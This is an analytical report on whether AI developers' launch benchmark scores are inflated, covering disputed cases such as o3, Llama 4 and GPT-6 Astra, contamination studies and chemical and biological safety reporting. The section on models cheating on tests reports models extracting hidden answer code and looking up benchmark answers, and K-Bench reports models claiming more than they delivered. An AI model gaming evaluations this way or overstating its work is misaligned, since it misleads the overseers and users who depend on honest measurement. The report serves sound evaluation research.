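Later retests don't necessarily correct the impression left by a developer's own score. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that the wider community usually cites numbers from sources other than the independent evaluators Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis. A developer may therefore lose little if an independent score is lower than its own.

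### What a retest cannot detect

Rerunning the benchmarks that a developer chose cannot show whether the developer picked ones that favor its model. According to the blog Live in the Future, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report on its V4 model put it about two months behind the best US models, while NIST found a lag of eight months on tests it had committed to in advance. The blog calls this a fourfold inflation, but the two estimates used different tests, so every score in DeepSeek's report could be accurate, with a reporting gap of zero.

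A retest on the same questions also does not reveal contamination. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reports evidence that all the models it examined had seen some of the benchmark's problems and solutions in training, and that this made them more likely to succeed.

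## Individual model launches with disputed scores

Averages rarely show how a particular score came about. The public record is detailed enough to explain, at least in part, the disputed launch scores of OpenAI's o3, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Like case reports in medicine, these examples can show that something happens but not how often.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024. In a livestream quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's Mark Chen said existing models solved less than 2% of the problems, while o3 solved over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers. The 25% score got the attention, although OpenAI's chart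 also gave o3 a score under 10%.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for the released model (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). This is about 15 points below the headline score, but nearly the same as the lower score on the chart.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, used more computing power, or run different problems, since the benchmark had 180 problems in November 2024 and Epoch AI later used 290. The change in problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A model that solved 25% of the original 180 would have solved 45. If the later set included all 180, that model would score at least 15.5% on it, even if it failed every new problem.

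The ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of visual puzzles, allows a cleaner comparison because the same outside organisation, ARC Prize, tested both versions of o3. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives scores of 76% and 88% for the December preview, depending on how much computing power it used. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. (At high effort it answered only 37 of 100 tasks, too few for a reliable score.) OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that customers could not get as much computing power as the preview had used. It also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The preview's scores were therefore accurate, but customers could not buy the model or the computing power that produced them.

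The dispute over o3 also concerned OpenAI's funding of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and could see the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch AI was still finishing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI, so it could not yet use them to check o3's reported score of 25%.

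Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. The title quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims. OpenAI's staff denied training on FrontierMath or on anything designed to resemble it.

Access to the problems does not easily explain the 15-point gap, because training on them would instead make a model score higher on those problems than on new ones. Epoch AI looked for that difference in a later model in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those it did not. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, but with only 53 withheld problems in the main set, a gap there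 would have to reach about 15 points to be significant. Even finding no gap in GPT-5.4 Pro would not rule one out in o3.

Epoch AI received funding from OpenAI but published a score far below OpenAI's headline score. It also published a score of 2% for xAI's Grok 4 on the hardest tier, although xAI had paid for that evaluation. These are only two cases, but the developer's funding did not lead to a flattering result in either.

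### Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, similar to a chess rating. A model that scores *d* points higher than another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, or about 64% for a 100-point lead.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a second-place score of 1417 and attributed it to "an experimental chat version", a different model from the one people could download. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Llama 4*, called the results "fake" and criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind them.

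Three days after the launch, the Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. They wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the customized model's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When the operators added the downloadable version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

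Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, points out that the Arena did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. Meta denied inflating its scores. According to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, said outsiders could not reproduce results because cloud services differed.

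In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was well placed to know, but he was also leaving to start a rival company after a falling-out over Meta's direction. The public evidence supports his claim for Chatbot Arena but is weaker for other tests. When Epoch AI ran the released Maverick on GPQA Diamond, the model scored 2.8 points below Meta's figure, a gap that could be due to chance.

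### Private testing on the Arena

The customised Maverick was one of many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Arena before the launch. A developer with this access could submit several unnamed variants, see how users voted, publish the best variant's score and withdraw the others. A summary of the paper names Meta, Google and OpenAI as the most notable users of private testing.

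Part of the gain from picking the best-scoring variant is luck. If all 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. That part of the gain should fade if the winning model is released and collects fresh votes. But variants also differ in how much voters like them, and picking one that voters prefer raises the score for as long as the test lasts. Whether customers benefit depends on whether the developer releases that variant and whether customers want what the voters liked.

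The researchers also found that the Arena showed closed models to users more often and removed fewer of them, so their developers collected more prompts and votes to train on. The researchers estimated that even limited extra Arena data could raise a model's result on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms, for example from a 20% win rate to about 42%.

The Arena's operators accepted some of the criticism, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, but disputed several numbers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points or more, on the grounds that the numbers behind it are unrelated to Chatbot Arena. Those numbers came from a simulation, so the size of the real effect is unknown. The operators also said they publish a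 score only for the model a developer releases. Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address the main objection, that a developer can still try dozens of variants and drop the low-scoring ones without disclosing them.

The researchers and the operators also disagreed about the share of open models on the leaderboard. The researchers put it at 8.8%, while the operators put it at 40.9% and said the lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Much of the apparent advantage of closed developers can therefore depend on what counts as open, which matters for any study that sorts developers into groups.

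The critics also had an interest. Cohere sells to businesses, and The Logic notes that its co-founder Nick Frosst had earlier said the Arena does not show whether a model suits them. The paper proposes capping private variants and banning the withdrawal of low scores, rules that would apply equally to Cohere and its larger rivals.

### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its launch page for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, took it down, and put it back up later that afternoon with different scores. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. The table shows the scores that changed most. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's model.

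| Score | First version | Early evening, 3 September | Evening, 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, internal version, Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

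For a few hours, Astra appeared to hallucinate about a fifth as often as its predecessor, rather than a third. Its lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics rose from about 10 points to 20, then settled at about 15.

Other changes made Astra look less impressive. On a health benchmark, Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6% to 58.1%, and that of Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 54.5% to 56.4%. Sol's higher ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller. Astra's coding score, however, rose by 0.2 points.

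The changes in the mathematics scores look large partly because the test is small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41. The percentages correspond to 40 of those 41 problems solved for Astra, and to 36, then 32, then 34 for Fable 5.1. A change of two or four problems is about what one would expect from rerunning a model or changing a setting, but that does not explain why OpenAI changed a rival's score twice in about a day. Forlini reports that rivals' scores usually come from published leaderboards.

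OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimate for the available model. It first blamed the page's disappearance on a software bug, then on an internet outage, and finally said that it could not disclose the reason but that the reason was unrelated to the scores. It was considering restoring Sol's 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

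Outside experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised and said that settings often change in the last days before a launch. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that this helps their marketing. They also noted that OpenAI's technical document did not give the number of questions in its hallucination test. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is noise.

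Astra's largest discrepancy was on ARC-AGI-3, and it came from the choice of harness rather than the edits. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave a score of 98.6%, and the published page gave 99.99%. The published score is almost the same as the 99.9% the ARC Prize Foundation reported in OpenAI's harness, but about 37 points above the 63% it reported in the standard harness. Forlini notes that even 63% was well above any other public model's score at the time.

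### Whether the business models explain these cases

When OpenAI previewed o3, it earned money mainly from ChatGPT subscriptions and was spending large sums of investors' money. It had raised $6.6 billion two months earlier, and three months later it announced a round of up to $40 billion. This timing fits the prediction that developers who rely on investors inflate more before they raise money. o3 was also not yet on sale, which fits too, because no customer could be disappointed by it. But OpenAI has raised money so often that almost any launch would fall shortly before a round.

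By the time of the Astra launch, OpenAI had more sources of income, and Forlini mentions a possible stock market listing in 2027. A company preparing to list has reasons both to make its scores look better and to avoid visible mistakes. OpenAI reversed some of the most flattering changes within about a day. Because OpenAI has nearly every source of income, its two cases would fit almost any theory about business models.

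Meta's case is more informative because it goes against the predictions. Meta makes its money from advertising and released Llama 4 for free, and both facts suggested small reporting gaps. Money could still explain the case. TBPN Digest's *Meta's Llama 4 launch sparks open-source debate* (2025) argues that Meta releases free models to stop other AI companies from controlling access to its advertising business, which would make a high rank valuable. But the same business model would have explained an accurate score equally well. Open weights may have sped up the discovery of the discrepancy, since anyone could compare the downloadable model with the one on the Arena.

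LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun's account suggests that the pressure may have come from the team's wish to impress its own management rather than from revenue, and that wish could arise under any business model.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats the FrontierMath and Llama 4 cases as signs that well-resourced companies use benchmarks as a tool of power, while conceding that widespread intentional misconduct is hard to prove. The private testing on the Arena fits this explanation better than one based on how companies earn money, because Meta, Google and OpenAI have different sources of income but are all large and famous.

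### Why the known cases involve famous companies

Small developers have had disputed launches too. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, an open-weight model he described as the best open model in the world. Artificial Analysis could not reproduce the reported scores and found that the model did worse than the Llama model it was built on. A later review by Shumer's collaborator found that a bug in the test code had inflated two of the mathematics scores. The case became known because the size of the claim drew a week of wide attention to a previously unknown model.

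A disputed score becomes known only if somebody retests the model or compares versions of its launch page, finds a discrepancy and gets others to report it. Fortune had an advance draft of the Astra page, and the Internet Archive saved at least six copies in one afternoon. Most small developers never get that much attention.

Suppose famous developers launch 100 models and obscure ones launch 1,000, and a fifth of the scores in each group are badly inflated. If outsiders expose 80% of the cases from famous developers and 2% of those from obscure ones, the public learns of 16 and 4 cases respectively. Famous developers would then account for 80% of the known cases but about 9% of all cases, even though both groups inflate scores at the same rate.

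A developer's business model can likewise affect whether an inflated score is exposed. Anyone can run an open-weight model, and millions of people can try one that comes with a consumer subscription, but independent testers may never get access to a model sold only under private contracts. A developer that publishes a low score beside its high one, as OpenAI did for o3, also gives critics more evidence than one that publishes nothing.

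None of the disputed launches here involves a developer that sells mainly to enterprises. *Nobody's Perfect* mentions another dispute, in which critics accused xAI of publishing misleading charts for Grok 3, and xAI does not sell mainly to enterprises either. We would expect this pattern if enterprise customers restrain developers, but it is weak evidence. If a third of all launches came from enterprise sellers, five launches picked at random would include none of theirs about 13% of the time, and these five were not picked at random.

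## Performance on new questions and in real use

To measure a new-question gap, researchers need fresh questions exactly as hard as those on the public benchmark.

### A rebuilt school mathematics test

GSM8K is a benchmark of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a matching set, GSM1k, which people at the data company Scale AI wrote without language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed about as many steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers threw out any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the researchers kept 1,205 of these so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

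The researchers checked in three ways whether the new problems matched the old ones from GSM8K. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, solvers finished an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

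The worst of the newer models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's had gaps at almost every size, as did Google's Gemma models to a lesser extent. GPT, Gemini and Claude models had little or no gap. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 3 points for a model that scores around 80%, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

The largest gaps were in models that companies give away, but the study can't show whether this reflects the business model or the models' strength. The models that companies sell also tend to be their strongest. Google gives away Gemma and sells Gemini. Mistral Large, which Mistral sells, was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues think strong models learn to reason well enough to solve new problems even if they saw the old ones in training. They doubt that Mistral kept only its largest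 model free of contamination.

Memorisation explains only part of the gap. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps, but there were exceptions in both directions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also create a gap by training on similar problems or by releasing the snapshot that scores best. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that scores alone are not enough to tell whether a gap has one of these causes or reflects an uncontrolled difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions.

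### Leaked questions in newer models

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that indicates how much contamination can raise scores. A small Qwen model trained on clean data plus three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained only on a similar amount of clean data. Contamination made no difference on one of the six. A version trained on far more clean data averaged 61.2%, a larger gain than contamination produced.

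*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for leaked questions directly. The researchers gave each of four base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched the original. They also recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong.

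| Base model | GSM8K questions leaked | HumanEval (coding) questions leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 0.8% | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 5.1% | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 4.4% | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 80.1% | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The adjustment moves Baidu's model from first place to last. This is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. On HumanEval, for example, the adjustment cuts Baidu's score from 100% to 3.7%, which can't be a fair measure of the model's coding ability. The 16.6-point drop is therefore an upper limit on what the detected leaks added, but the strict matching rule may have missed other leaks.

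All four companies release open weights, and Baidu, Tencent and Xiaomi earn most of their money from other products. A study of business models might well group them together and report an average loss of about six points, although individual losses range from 1.3 to 16.6. Differences this large within a group would make it hard to detect differences between groups.

The same researchers also tested two assistants on MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Memorised solutions from public code probably didn't cause the drops, because DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the public projects, according to Epoch AI. But the changed tasks may be harder. Without a comparison of how well people do on each version,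 the drops are weaker evidence than those on GSM1k.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's output also seemed to reflect some of the rules in another benchmark's hidden tests. On nine of 63 command-line tasks, it included rules that were not in the instructions, compared with one task for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An AI judge counted these cases, and some may be lucky guesses. If the difference is real, classifying developers by business model would miss it, because both models come from the same company.

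### Reported and unreported benchmarks

Developers might train towards the benchmarks they advertise, or advertise the ones on which their models happen to do well. In either case, models should look more capable on benchmarks that developers report than on benchmarks they don't. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with a statistical model that puts all AI models on one scale:

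score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The researchers counted a benchmark as reported if at least one of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder. This left nine reported benchmarks, and they chose ten unreported ones. They then used each set separately to estimate each model's capability. They included one benchmark in both sets to put the two estimates on the same scale, and repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

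Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals two to three months of progress. On a benchmark with α = 1, it would raise a score of 50% to 53%. The researchers then split the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance produced a difference this large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the difference was not statistically significant.

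The test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Ho and colleagues don't report its power, but the average p-value allows a rough estimate. If the differences from random splits are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is between 0.10 and 0.16 units. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, the test would then need that difference to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. The loose definition of a reported benchmark may also have diluted any effect, since one developer might have trained for a benchmark that the other seven ignored.

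Google DeepMind funded the study, employed two of its five authors, and had models in the data. The test pools all developers, so it cannot show whether results differ by business model.

One finding does differ by developer. Some Claude models did better than the statistical model predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies specialise. Anthropic has many programmers among its customers, which gives it a good reason to train for coding, but it would also have a reason to train for the coding benchmark those customers look at. The results fit both explanations.

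### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up set of 500 real software problems, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, so they rejected working solutions. Others checked for features that the description did not specify.

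To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem. Given a fragment of one problem's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a third problem and its fix from the identification number alone. The problems come from public code that many developers train on, so the developers may have included them in training data unintentionally.

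The two flaws reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that would reject other correct solutions. The engineers' figure implies about 82 flawed problems. If none of them could be solved without prior knowledge of the fix, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. But Vals AI's archived leaderboard from September 2026 lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, so each must have solved more than 60 of the 82. Either the models had memorized something about the fixes, or many of the flawed problems could be solved without prior knowledge.

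The audit shows no pattern by business model, because OpenAI did not publish a contamination rate for each developer and its examples come from three companies with different sources of income. Anthropic held the record on the benchmark at the time, so OpenAI had an interest in retiring it, but OpenAI used its own model as one of its main examples of contamination.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the errors lower scores, but engineers judged that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks were too lenient, so incomplete solutions could pass.

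Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both already mentioned possible memorisation in footnotes to their launch scores that spring, but kept publishing the scores.

### Models that cheat on tests

A model can also get a high score by cheating. NIST counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if the instructions did not forbid it. For example, Scale AI found models searching the internet for benchmark answers. When it blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

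Cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret. The non-profit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

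| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks.

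Whether cheating counts as success or failure changes the result by a factor of more than 20. If a developer counted it as success and an outsider counted it as failure, the reporting gap would be very large even if both described their methods honestly. If neither noticed the cheating, there would be no reporting gap, but users would still find the model less capable than its score suggested.

OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. NIST cites research in which more capable models generally cheated more, so the high cheating rate may reflect the model's ability and is not evidence about OpenAI's business model. Anthropic's models cheat too. VentureBeat reports that the company Datacurve caught Claude reading the answers on existing benchmarks, though Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE.

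### From tests to everyday work

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written solutions that had passed the automated tests and would have rejected many of them. METR does not see this as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, because better prompting or human feedback might fix many of the problems. But a customer who expects a model that scores 60% to resolve 60% of real bugs is likely to be disappointed.

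*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on each of 178 requests that scientists had sent to K-Dense, the company where the researchers work. Three AI judges graded the results from the transcripts and any files the models had produced. A grade of 8 out of 10 meant that a scientist would accept the work with minor edits, and 47.6% of the grades were below 8. The most common problem, noted in 31.4% of the judges' assessments, was that a model claimed more than it had delivered.

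K-Bench gives separate results for each model, but there was no clear winner. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, while two of the three judges ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Researchers can't subtract K-Bench grades from benchmark percentages to measure the gap between benchmark scores and performance in real use, but they could check whether some developers' models rank lower on real requests than on their launch pages. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* makes a similar comparison for one model. Kimi K3's coding scores were close to those of GPT-5.6, but on LatchBio's biology tests it did about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6. The model may just be better at coding than at biology.

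The prediction that enterprise sellers have smaller gaps assumes that customers notice when a product disappoints them. A randomised experiment by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gives some reason to doubt this, although it did not compare AI developers. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on about half of them. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The misjudgment is more relevant, because customers who can't tell whether a product helps them will not put much pressure on its seller.

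An older kind of AI provides a clearer example of a field gap. Epic, which sells medical record software, supplied hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so random guessing would give 0.5.

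*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of only 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Epic disputed the findings and argued that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. In 2022, it revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data.

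Epic depends on enterprise contracts, and its customers had the patient records needed to check its claims. Even so, hundreds of hospitals used the model before the Michigan study appeared. Epic is only one company, and its product is unlike today's language models, but the case counts against the idea that enterprise customers reliably keep a seller's claims accurate.

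## Safety evaluations run by developers and by outsiders

Hospitals could compare Epic's sepsis predictions with their own patients' records, but a customer has no similar way to check whether an AI model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Outsiders therefore depend on developers for evidence about safety even more than for evidence about capability.

### Hazard tests and conduct tests

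A hazard test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as troubleshoot the laboratory work needed to grow a virus. Testers often switch off some safeguards first to find out what the model can do. A safeguard or conduct test measures how the model behaves, for example whether it refuses a dangerous request or replies "I don't know" when it lacks an answer.

A developer wants its model to look good on conduct tests. Its incentives on hazard tests are mixed, because customers often pay for the skills those tests measure. A biotechnology company wants a model that can fix a failed experiment, so the developer gains from a high score on a biology benchmark. But if the same skill leads the developer to classify the model as dangerous, it would prefer a low score, because it may then have to add filters, delay the launch or answer to a regulator.

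### How weak testing understates a hazard

A developer can get a low hazard score without falsifying anything if it makes little effort to draw out the model's full ability. Drawing out that ability, which researchers call elicitation, takes good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts.

If a model gives a working answer to one difficult step 20% of the time, its expected score on that step would be 20% on a test with one attempt per question. But a person who can try ten times, and can recognise a working answer, will get at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, if the attempts are independent. So although publishing the best of several runs inflates a capability score, a single-attempt score on a hazard test may be misleadingly low.

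The format of the questions also affects results. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, tests how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, use this case to show how a choice of format can hide an increase in a dangerous skill.

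They suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling, although a score of 59% seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the format to hide o3's progress. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, and OpenAI had made another biology test harder by removing the answer options.

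A developer can also leave out a comparison that would make a score alarming. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, which took the test in an easier format than the humans did.

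### Three developers' reports on chemical and biological tests

Those two examples come from a wider comparison of three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues checked each chemical and biological benchmark in the reports against STREAM, a standard that lists what a reader needs to know to interpret such a test, including how many questions it has, which safeguards were on, and how well human experts do.

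Eight of the 23 criteria in the summary were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partially met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. The table shows the best-documented benchmark in each report.

| Report | Criteria at least partially met, best-documented benchmark |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports gave full details of elicitation, so a reader could not tell whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test. None stated concretely what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk rating. A developer that hasn't set these criteria in advance can more easily explain away a worrying result.

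Some of the tests are also private. Anthropic's report included 33 questions about biological weapons that outsiders have not seen, and it gave no example. Even if outsiders had the questions, a score of 50% on 33 questions would have a standard error of almost nine percentage points.

The three companies were already among the most open about such tests, and others published too little for Reed and colleagues to compare. The reports are now well over a year old, and the researchers had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Missing details make it harder to find out whether a score is wrong, but they don't make it wrong.

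### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, so the tests mostly measured the behaviour of the models themselves. The table summarises the results of OpenAI's tests.

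| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores, level with o3 |
| Following the operator's instructions when a user's conflict with them | Slightly better than o3 and much better than OpenAI's other models |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | Refused up to 70% of questions, with low accuracy on those they answered |
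| Avoiding deceptive scheming | Sonnet 4 among the best, along with o3; Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did less well |

OpenAI and Anthropic showed no obvious tendency to find fault mainly with each other's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI found Claude did better on several tests, while Anthropic found that o3 behaved most robustly of the models it assessed. Anthropic was more critical of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which cooperated more often with misuse, including requests for help making drugs.

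But the conflicting-instructions test was harder for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's staff had written it by looking for prompts that defeated those models and then replayed the same prompts to Claude. On one of the jailbreak tests, Claude appeared to do worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected for its automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knows its own models much better than its rival's.

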